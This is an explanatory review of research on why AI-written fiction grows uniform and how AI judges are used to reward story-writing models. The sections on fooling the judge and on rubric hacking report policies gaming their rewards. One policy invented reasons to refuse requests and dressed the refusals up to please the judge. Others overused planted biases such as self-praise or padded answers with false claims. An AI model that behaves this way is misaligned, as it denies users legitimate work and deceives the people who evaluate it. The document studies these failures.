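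where ρ is the story's probability under the starting model, r is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Two stories with equal rewards keep their original odds, so a rater who scored equally good stories equally would not make them any more alike.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do not score them equally. Psychologists have found that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect raters to favour familiar text slightly, which they call typicality bias, and they write the reward as

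r = true quality + α log ρ

The starting model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so its log-probability serves as a measure of familiarity, and α sets the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the first formula turns the bias into an extra power of ρ, and the trained policy's probability for a story becomes proportional to

ρ^(1 + α/β) · exp(true quality / β)

Suppose the starting model begins a story in one of two equally good ways, using the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, and rescaling them to add to one gives about 77 and 23 percent. If β is halved, the exponent is 5 and the split is about 88 to 12.

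The effect is easier to see with more openings. Suppose one opening has a probability of 19 percent and nine others have 9 percent each. With an exponent of 3, the probability of the most common opening rises to 51 percent, and the chance that two stories begin the same way rises from 11 to 29 percent. Researchers call this narrowing of outputs mode collapse.

The bias behind these figures would barely show in the ratings. In the example with two openings, it adds 0.2 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.08 points, to the familiar one's score. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would then choose that opening 52 percent of the time. An unfamiliar opening that was 0.08 points better would keep its original share, so the bias matters most where many texts are about equally good. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tie-breaker and think ties are common in creative writing.

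### Evidence for the bias

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of chatbot answers with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. They measured probability with two base models (models given only their initial training, on existing text) and estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of 0.07.

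In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in 54 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. Only some of these preferences are human judgments, because GPT-4 supplied them in one dataset and another is a mixture.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. These datasets are also not mainly about fiction, although a preference for familiar text would fit the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which general readers liked smooth passages.

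The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 500-token story, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to only about 0.001 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.01, which would hardly narrow the range of stories. The bias itself is fairly well supported, but either training exaggerates it or something else causes much of the collapse.

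### Asking for several stories at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy they call verbalized sampling, which changes the request but not the model. The user asks for five stories and the probability of each, instead of a single story. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a range of stories is a range.

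When asked directly to continue "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With the new request, it wrote about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song. The repeated name is also typical. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a definition of "slop" as phrasing that models use orders of magnitude more often than people do, with character names as one of four types of slop.

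Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. People who compared pairs of outputs also noticed a difference:

| Rated diversity (1 = very similar, 4 = very dissimilar) | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

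For jokes, asking for a list accounted for nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities in a test of simple questions with many possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for many answers covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6 percent. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 89.3 percent. The test did not involve stories, so its results do not contradict the ratings in the table.

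The method can also reduce quality. Zhang and colleagues report that the basic version scored somewhat lower than the direct request, with a smaller drop for larger models. More elaborate versions scored as well as the direct request or better. Another language model, not human readers, gave these scores.

### Do different models write the same thing?

A reader could escape one model's habits by using several models, if their habits differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* by having 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests from the WildChat logs, 50 times per request. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

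As a baseline for these numbers, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. But such pairs mostly answer different requests, so one answer may be about a new religion and the other about oxygen. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of pairs in Jiang and colleagues' own test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. This still shows some convergence, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same request. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* concedes that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

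The dispute extends to the paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two clusters of answers, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the answers from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90 percent of them and weaving in only 3 percent. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80 percent used the river. They object to the description of two clusters because prompting could still draw out the many rare alternatives to the dominant metaphor. But for a reader who sees only a few answers, a set in which 90 percent use the river is hardly more varied than two clusters would be.

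Neither paper compares the models with people. The metaphor of time as a river goes back to Heraclitus, and a hundred human writers might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers through crowdsourcing but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Machine stories beside published ones

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using published fiction. Its researchers, from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, took 10,272 short stories from books, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged about 4,750 words, far longer than the passages in most of the experiments on readers' tastes.

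Language models then labeled every story on 304 features, most of them choices about plot, time and character rather than wording. People who checked a sample of 240 of these labels largely agreed with them (a kappa of 0.84).

| Share of stories | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices bring about the resolution | 69% | 46% |
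| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

None of the AI habits is a fault in itself. A rater who reads one story with a single tidy plot and a clear theme may reasonably score it higher for those traits, and would notice the pattern only after reading many more stories.

The human stories also varied more. Russell and colleagues treated each story's features as coordinates and found that human stories lay on average 22 percent further from their common centre than a model's stories lay from theirs. The human story was the rarest of the six written to the same prompt 57.8 percent of the time, against 16.7 percent by chance. They measured rarity as distance from the 25 most similar stories. The 57.8 percent figure may exaggerate the difference, because there were five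 AI stories for every human one, which gave an AI story more chances of a close neighbour.

The comparison sets thousands of stories by many human authors against thousands by each single model, and one prolific novelist might look just as narrow as a model. But the five models also resembled one another. The average distance between the centres of two models was 4.3, compared with 6.6 between a model and the human authors. It is also fair to compare one model with many authors when many people ask the same few models for stories, because the model's output would replace the work of many authors.

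Improving the sentences would not remove this similarity. After the researchers had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and similar faults in 278 of its own stories, a classifier that used only narrative features could still tell them from human stories almost as well as before (it scored 93.9 out of 100, down from 95.5). However, all five models had been through several stages of training, so the study cannot show which stage made their stories alike.

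### Which stage of training narrows the output

Raters' taste for the familiar may not be the main cause, because in one study most of the drop in variety came before training on preferences began. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, a family of open models with a saved copy after each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4 percent out of a possible 100. The score fell to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates prepared answers, and to 10.8 percent after direct preference optimisation, the stage that trains on preferences.

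The preference stage therefore halved the variety that was left, but about 70 percent of the total loss came earlier, before the model was trained on any comparisons. Imitating prepared answers can narrow a model's writing for reasons unrelated to raters. The answers may come from few writers or share a style, and Zhang and colleagues themselves cite work that attributes the narrowing to overfitting and the rigid format of chat training.

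Other studies place the loss at different points:

- *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two models that went through the same three stages with different data. One lost most of its variety at supervised fine-tuning and the other at preference optimisation, and they ended up about equally narrow. A third model, which went straight from the first training to reinforcement learning, typically kept 94 percent of its variety.
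- *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites an experiment in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimisation reduced it. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, where answers that all mean the same thing may simply be correct.
- *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which follows the fiction of one model family through its training, cites earlier findings that RLHF reduces variety compared with supervised fine-tuning alone.

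The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much as the training stage. Reinforcement learning does not have to destroy variety, though a reward learned from readers might reduce it more than the reward in the first of these studies did. To show how much raters' taste contributes to the loss of variety, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same comparisons, one with the raters' bias and one without it.

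### Rewarding difference

Developers could also change what the training rewards. Zhang and colleagues mention work by Chung and others (2025) among the attempts to restore variety through training. The general idea is to score a story partly by its difference from the others that the policy writes for the same prompt:

reward = rating + λ · difference from the other stories

Suppose readers rate one plot 7 and another 6.5, and a story's reward is its rating plus a bonus of λ times the share of the other stories that use the other plot. If λ is 2 and there is no KL penalty, the two plots earn the same reward when the policy uses the better one 62.5 percent of the time. The average rating is then 6.8 instead of 7. If λ is below 0.5, the bonus never makes up for the lower rating, and the policy writes only the better plot. Variety lowers the average rating here only because readers rate the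 second plot lower.

The larger danger is that a model can easily write stories that are different but no good. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding that sampling less probable words did little to increase a text's judged novelty and more to make it incoherent. A model rewarded for difference could collect the bonus by writing nonsense that resembles nothing else. The quality rating has to count for enough to prevent this, so the raters' tastes again influence what the model writes.

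Two methods from 2026 start by changing what the model imitates. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a base model further on creative writing chosen for its variety of style and narrative, then applies reinforcement learning. It adds the extra training because reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already write.

In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) teach a trained model by example, without rewarding difference, to insert markers that open passages written more like a base model's. They report that its stories were at least as varied as those from several models combined, with no loss of quality. Annotators also judged its output more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3 percent of cases. The variety measurements are more relevant evidence, because Doshi and Hauser's raters gave higher novelty marks to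 stories that had become more alike.

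## AI judges as the source of reward for fiction

Training a story-writing model by reinforcement learning takes thousands of scored stories, and developers now get most of those scores from other models, partly because they are cheaper than human judges. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) spent about $60 on AI judgments for a whole training run, in which prompts asked for stories of up to 4,000 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $7.50 for each judgment of a short passage, so $60 would have bought eight of their judgments.

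An AI judge may be a reward model fitted to people's choices, or a general-purpose model that developers instruct to score stories. Most recent projects combine it with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of stories for the same prompt, and the judge scores them all. Each story's advantage, the number that decides how training treats it, is

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

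Training makes stories with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Only score differences within the group matter, so a judge that scores stories with a twist too highly trains the policy to write twists.

### Votes on Reddit as the measure of quality

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of stories by their votes on r/WritingPrompts, a section of Reddit where people write stories to a shared prompt and readers vote for those they like. Raw votes favor earlier stories, which have more time to collect them, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also required both stories to have at least ten votes and the winner to be clearly ahead. The winner was the longer story in 65 percent of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training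 and 2,480 for testing.

The filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained on far more pairs, but without the rule about posting dates, levelled off at 65 percent accuracy on the test. The model reached 70 percent when trained with that rule but no correction for length, and it usually gave the longer story the higher score.

The best reward model trained on the filtered pairs agreed with the votes 78 percent of the time. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73 percent of the time. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a surprise twist, a punchline or wordplay. A policy trained on this reward would probably learn to include these features.

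The researchers also tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and 46 people recruited online compared the two. They preferred the story it ranked best 56.4 percent of the time. Some of the drop from 78 percent is expected, because votes pool many readers' opinions, while each of these people gave only their own. The general readers in Chakrabarty's study did not agree with each other much more often than that. But the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, and by the Bradley-Terry formula, 56.4 percent corresponds to a gap of only about a quarter of a point. Fein and colleagues treat the result as validation of the reward model, but it is weak evidence.

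Results on five outside sets of writing comparisons, largely machine-written text and edited drafts, give more reason to doubt the reward model. Its accuracy was between 47 and 54 percent on four of the sets, about the same as guessing, and 67 percent on the fifth. A policy in training produces machine-written text, so the reward model's accuracy on stories by Reddit users is a poor guide to how reliable its rewards would be. Fein and colleagues propose using the reward model to guide future story-writing models, but they did not train one with it.

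### Judges that write out their reasons

In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba instead asked professional screenwriters, who compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations but did not explain their choices. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same pairs and write out its reasons. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, because models often favour a story for its position in the pair. The researchers kept the reasons only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, which left about 1,400 examples.

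A smaller model learned to imitate these examples. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on extra pairs where several leading models agreed. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

| Judge | Whose preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues' reward model | Reddit voters | 78% |
| Fein and colleagues' judge that gives reasons | Reddit voters | 72% |
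| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reddit voters | 73% |
| Li and colleagues' judge that gives reasons | Screenwriters | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenwriters | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screenwriters | 60.0% |
| Li and colleagues' ordinary reward model | Screenwriters | 54.1% |

The two projects reached opposite conclusions about written reasons, but they ran different tests. Fein and colleagues had their judge copy GPT-4.1's reasons, and it did worse than the same kind of judge giving only a verdict. Li and colleagues filtered the reasons against human choices and then trained the judge further on its verdicts. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, which outputs a number, not with a judge that had the same training but gave no reasons. Their ordinary reward model also learned from far fewer human comparisons than the one trained on Reddit votes. Reasons may therefore help mainly when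 human ratings are scarce.

Li and colleagues trained a story writer with their judge. They started from a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on a large amount of fiction, and gave it a background, an outline and character profiles. Because the judge can only compare texts, the procedure picked one continuation from each group at random as a reference. Each of the others received +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if it preferred the reference. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the trained model to the starting model in 72.4 percent of cases and the starting model in 17.5 percent. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 59.1 and 25.4 percent.

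The most useful comparison was between two story-writing models trained the same way except for the judge. People preferred stories from the model trained with the reasoning judge to stories from the one trained with the ordinary reward model, with a win rate of 62.7 percent. A judge that agrees with screenwriters 68 percent of the time can therefore be good enough to improve stories, at least over the amount of training in this experiment. The story-writing models were trained on excerpts from published novels, each at most 2,000 characters long.

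### Adding rules that a checker can verify

Some writing requirements are objective. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, give the example of an advertising slogan that must begin with X and use no more than 15 words. A slogan that broke the rules scored 9.0 for quality and one that followed them scored 8.9, so training on quality scores alone would have favoured the wrong one.

The researchers, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, trained a reward model on 200,000 human comparisons to judge quality. A second model listed the requirements in each prompt and checked whether a text met all of them. Any text that failed lost enough points to put it below its group's average, however well written it was. The penalty must be at least

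(n · v + n · γ − S) / (n − k)

where n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that broke a rule, v is the highest score among those, S is the sum of all the scores, and γ is how far below the average the offenders must end up. In one of their examples, three texts score 19 in total, the only offender scores 8, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The offender drops to 4, the average drops to 5, and training makes the offending text less probable.

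They also trained a model on the quality score alone. Its quality reward rose higher than that of any other version, but without the rules its texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell from 83.4 to 80.4 percent. The model trained with the penalty improved its IFEval score to 86.7 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated its writing 7.93 out of 10, up from 6.14 before training.

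People checked 200 of the outputs. They preferred the model trained with the penalty to the one trained on quality alone in 45.5 percent of cases, and to the one trained on a plain average of the two scores in 33.5 percent. The rest were ties or losses. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75 percent, which is exactly the result of counting each tie or loss in the first comparison as half a win. The human evidence is therefore more modest than the abstract suggests. It also concerns writing in general, such as a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, and not only stories.

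Rule checks work well for the problems they cover. Liao and colleagues were able to stop the growth in length because excessive length breaks word limits and formats that a checker can test, but no similar check exists for a sentimental ending.

### A detailed rubric and human stories for comparison

POLARIS, the project that spent $60 on judging, did without a trained reward model. Researchers from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Flash a rubric, a written list of criteria, and had it score every story during training:

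score = merits − faults + bonus − penalty

Six merits, such as character depth and narrative arc, are worth up to 100 points in total. Ten faults, such as over-explanation and predictability, can subtract up to 151 in total. Three of these faults came from comparing machine-written stories with human ones. A bonus and a penalty, worth up to 8 points each, cover anything not on the list.

The researchers adjusted the reward after noticing that short stories scored too well, since the judge has fewer chances to find a fault in them. They multiplied the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the requested length, down to a minimum of 0.15. A story half as long as requested thus kept about 71 percent of its reward.

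They also put a published human story in each group, alongside five stories by the policy. As training goes on, a policy's stories tend to get similar scores, which leaves little to learn from. The human story usually scored higher, so it gave the policy a better example to learn from. The researchers calculated the group's average from the five machine stories alone and limited the human story's influence to 40 percent of its normal weight.

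The method raised the score of a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, from 18.5 to 52.1 on new prompts, judged by GPT-5.4 instead of Gemini. The human stories scored 68.7. Without human stories in the groups, the trained model reached 49.7, so most of the gain came from the judge's scores. Training it only to imitate the human stories did far worse (−60.6). The researchers ran each version once, so they cannot say how much of the difference between 49.7 and 52.1 is luck.

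Two raters judged stories for 60 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. The trained model won 67.5 percent of comparisons with its starting point, counting ties as half (uncertainty range 55 to 80 percent). It did about as well as a version of Qwen three times its size. The raters agreed only moderately with each other. They praised the trained model's voice and its commitment to the prompt, but criticized its heavy, jargon-filled language and contradictory details.

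### When the policy learns to fool the judge

The writing projects above show that AI judges can improve writing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied memorised novels) examines what happens when training continues for longer. The researchers followed the method of Gao and colleagues and treated a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges on those scores. They then trained three policies on the smaller judges' rewards and checked the results with the gold judge.

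Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. In the table, an agreement of 100 would mean that a judge always gave the same score as the gold judge.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | The gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
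| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's example | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Training against any judge that did not reason ended in severe reward hacking. The gold judge's scores rose and then fell, following the over-optimisation curve that Gao and colleagues had described. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the gold judge prevented the hacking. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of texts barely predicted the quality of the policies it trained. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more than the 4B judge in the fourth row did, but the gold judge scored its policies much lower.

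At least one of the policies with high scores in the last two rows was not doing what users had asked. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from this policy, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, and found that it invented reasons to decline requests and added text that made the refusals look correct to the judge. Its scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly, probably because it had found this trick.

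The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used test, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 89.6 percent of the time. The policy, a small model, scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5, which got 85.2 percent. A high creative-writing score from an AI judge therefore doesn't prove that a model can write well.

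The gold judge's instructions already warned against manipulative outputs, because the researchers had seen some in early trials. Several stronger warnings against this particular trick also failed. One likely explanation is that the smaller judges inherited the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool a smaller judge could also fool the gold judge. If nobody had read the outputs, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence for reasoning judges.

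### Planting a bias to date the start of hacking

Researchers usually can't tell when reward hacking begins, because they don't know a judge's biases in advance or the true quality of each output. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. In their test environment, called CHERRL, the reward is

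clean score + 0.5 · b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary AI judge, and b is 1 if the output has a certain irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The feature might be particular words, a particular layout, a blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The bonus is large. The researchers counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with each of the four biases in turn. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated its start to the step by which the total reward had pulled away from the clean score and the favoured feature had become common among high-scoring outputs. On the instruction-following task, the model began to exploit the favoured words at step 116, the favoured layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478.

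To explain the differences, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds that a successful answer has a given feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20 percent of successful answers and 30 percent of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and about 0.43, and the ratio is about 0.58.

| Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
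|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy found a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to accompany good answers. Training then made the feature more common even before there was any separate incentive to use it. Six runs are few, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests a problem for fiction, where sensory detail and striking images do accompany good stories. If a judge slightly overrates them, a policy could begin to overuse them early, while its stories were still improving in other ways.

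Once hacking began, the feature usually became at least 40 points more common over the next 100 steps. The layout bias spread more slowly, perhaps because the model could produce that layout only 66 percent of the time even when asked. A policy that can't carry out a trick loses this protection once it becomes more capable.

The hacking also damaged the models. On the health questions, training without a planted bias raised the score on a standard test from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. The instruction-following models that had learned to hack did worse on a test of writing (3.9 or 4.0, compared with 4.4 without a planted bias). But on Arena-Hard, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the AI judge on that test also gives higher scores for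 such features.

### Rubrics misapplied and rubrics with gaps

A high rubric score can be wrong because the judge applied the rubric badly or because the rubric left out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes on medical and science questions. They trained one set of models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

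Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria with newly earned credit for which all three panel members rejected that credit. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With the strong judge, it did not rise, staying between 15 and 28 percent.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited things that the answer only implied, or accepted on-topic material that wasn't what the criterion asked for. A story judge could make all three mistakes. For example, if a rubric asks for an ending that resolves the plot through the heroine's own choice, a careless judge might accept any ending that resolves the plot.

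To find gaps in the rubrics, the researchers had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model for 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model for 78.4 percent when judging overall quality without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

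The likely reason is that 90.2 percent of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 percent rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. A policy could earn points by adding material, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers stress that this is a correlation, and they did not retrain a model with a more balanced rubric to see if the problem went away. The verdicts without the rubric also came from AI models, which may have biases of their own. But such models tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is stronger evidence.

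It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong, and this is probably even more true of stories. The POLARIS rubric partly offsets this imbalance because faults can take more points from a story than merits can add. But a fault lowers the score only if the rubric lists it or the judge detects it.

### A cure or a delay

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence that a stronger judge does more than delay the problem. With the strong judge, the share of wrong credits did not grow during training. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science. Li and colleagues' writing experiment supports the same conclusion, because people preferred stories from the model trained with the more accurate judge.

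Liu and colleagues provide the main evidence for delay. Larger judges without reasoning only postponed the decline, and the reasoning judges led to a trick that worked on stronger models. The two sets of results may be compatible if a policy needs a long time to find a good trick, since a short run could then end before the policy found one and look safe. POLARIS trained for 160 steps of 8 prompts each, whereas the sudden rise in Liu's experiment came after 700 to 1,000 much larger steps. Scores were still rising at the end of the POLARIS run, and its researchers expect longer training to help. It might, but the results do not rule out the policy eventually finding a way to fool Gemini 3 Flash.

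A panel should be harder to fool than a single judge if its members have different weaknesses. Both judges fooled in Liu's main tests came from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixed panel would also have been fooled. Mahmoud's panel had judges from three companies, but it still preferred worse answers when its rubric had gaps. That panel judged only finished answers. Using it as the reward would require at least three expensive judgments for every output in training.

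Rubrics can also change during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes omitting a random part of the rubric at each step and scoring all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A policy then has less to gain from a fixed template that satisfies the whole rubric. This may discourage formulaic writing aimed only at meeting the criteria, but it cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks. Expert criticism can supply those if developers keep using it to correct the judge.

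A less ambitious remedy is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the policy could not see the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The signal shows when a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but it would not reveal that the rubric itself rewards the wrong qualities.

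### What developers have said about prose

Companies seldom explain publicly why a model's prose has got worse. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that the company had got the writing wrong in GPT-5.2 and had put most of its effort into abilities such as reasoning and coding. That explanation is about priorities and gives no reason to blame AI judges. A model's prose can apparently get worse when nobody is optimising it, as well as when it is optimised for the wrong score.

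Rajendhran and colleagues report that models trained towards the merits in their rubric consistently wrote purple prose, so they added "overwrought language" to the list of faults. Their human raters still found the final model's language too heavy in places. One rater said of a story set in Osaka that many of its puns fell flat and that it seemed to be trying too hard. The added criterion may have reduced the problem, but the researchers did not have people compare models trained with and without it. The purple prose fits the earlier example of a policy that gains points from lush description while the story gets worse.

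### From short passages to long stories

Much of this would be easier to study on very short texts. People could check a judge's verdict on 200 words in a minute, and the model being trained could write thousands of such passages with little compute. Some people who work on machine writing therefore suggest first getting models to write well at that length, through training or better tools around the model, and then applying the lessons to longer work.

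Critics reply that the skill will not transfer. A model trained to avoid clumsy hints in 200 words may learn never to hint at anything, which removes the fault without teaching the model how to prepare a revelation over 5,000 words. They also doubt that more of the same training will help, because newer models are much more capable in general but, in their experience, not noticeably more tasteful.

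POLARIS gives the most direct evidence. It trained a model on prompts for stories of up to 4,000 words, then tested it on prompts for stories of up to 12,000. GPT-5.4 scored the results with the training rubric. The trained model's score for the shortest length range can be calculated from its scores for the other two ranges and its overall average.

| Length requested | Before training | After training | Human stories |
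|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 4,000 words | 35.1 | about 57 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 to 8,000 words | 8.7 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 8,000 to 12,000 words | −11.8 | 44.1 | 71.4 |

The gain was largest for the longest stories, which counts against the claim that nothing transfers. But the gain was large partly because the untrained model did so badly at that length. Training may mainly have taught the model to avoid severe failures, which is different from learning to plant a clue and resolve it forty pages later. The trained model also wrote only 72 percent of the requested length in the longest range, and its scores fell as the stories got longer, while scores for the human stories stayed steady.

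The experiment also tested a much smaller jump in length than the one in dispute. Going from 4,000 words to 12,000 triples the length, while going from 200 to 5,000 multiplies it by 25, and a 4,000-word story already has room for a beginning, a reversal and an end. The scores by length all come from an AI judge, since the human raters' results were not broken down by length. A fairer test would train one policy on 200-word passages and another on complete stories, using the same judge and the same total number of words, and have people read long stories from each.

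## Training a story writer on a small amount of expert criticism

A policy can learn to fool an AI judge. A human expert may be harder to fool but cannot score the many thousands of stories in a training run. An experiment from May 2026 tested a combination of the two. An AI judge scored most of the stories, and an expert wrote criticism of a small share of them for the judge to learn from.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics. Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger model from Anthropic, stood in for the human expert because the researchers needed an expert that could also score every story for comparison. They told Opus to insist on coherence and sound technique, to dislike clichés, overwrought writing and explicit philosophising, and to have no preference about themes. For each story, Opus wrote a detailed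 critique, then gave a score from 0 to 100.

### Checking the supervision against a stronger supervisor

This arrangement resembles sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than some people and worse than others. The less able group must get good work from the model, and the more able group then checks the result. Cotra pointed out that language models of the time could write better stories than some people, but not everyone.

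In the strict version, experts take no part in the training. Bowman and colleagues bring them in only at the end of each cycle, and in the comments under the post, Cotra endorsed a rule that no data from experts should enter the training at all. Excluding experts is meant to help find methods that would still work on a model better than every expert. The 2026 experiment breaks this rule because its judge learns from the expert's criticism. It tests how much a small amount of expert help can achieve.

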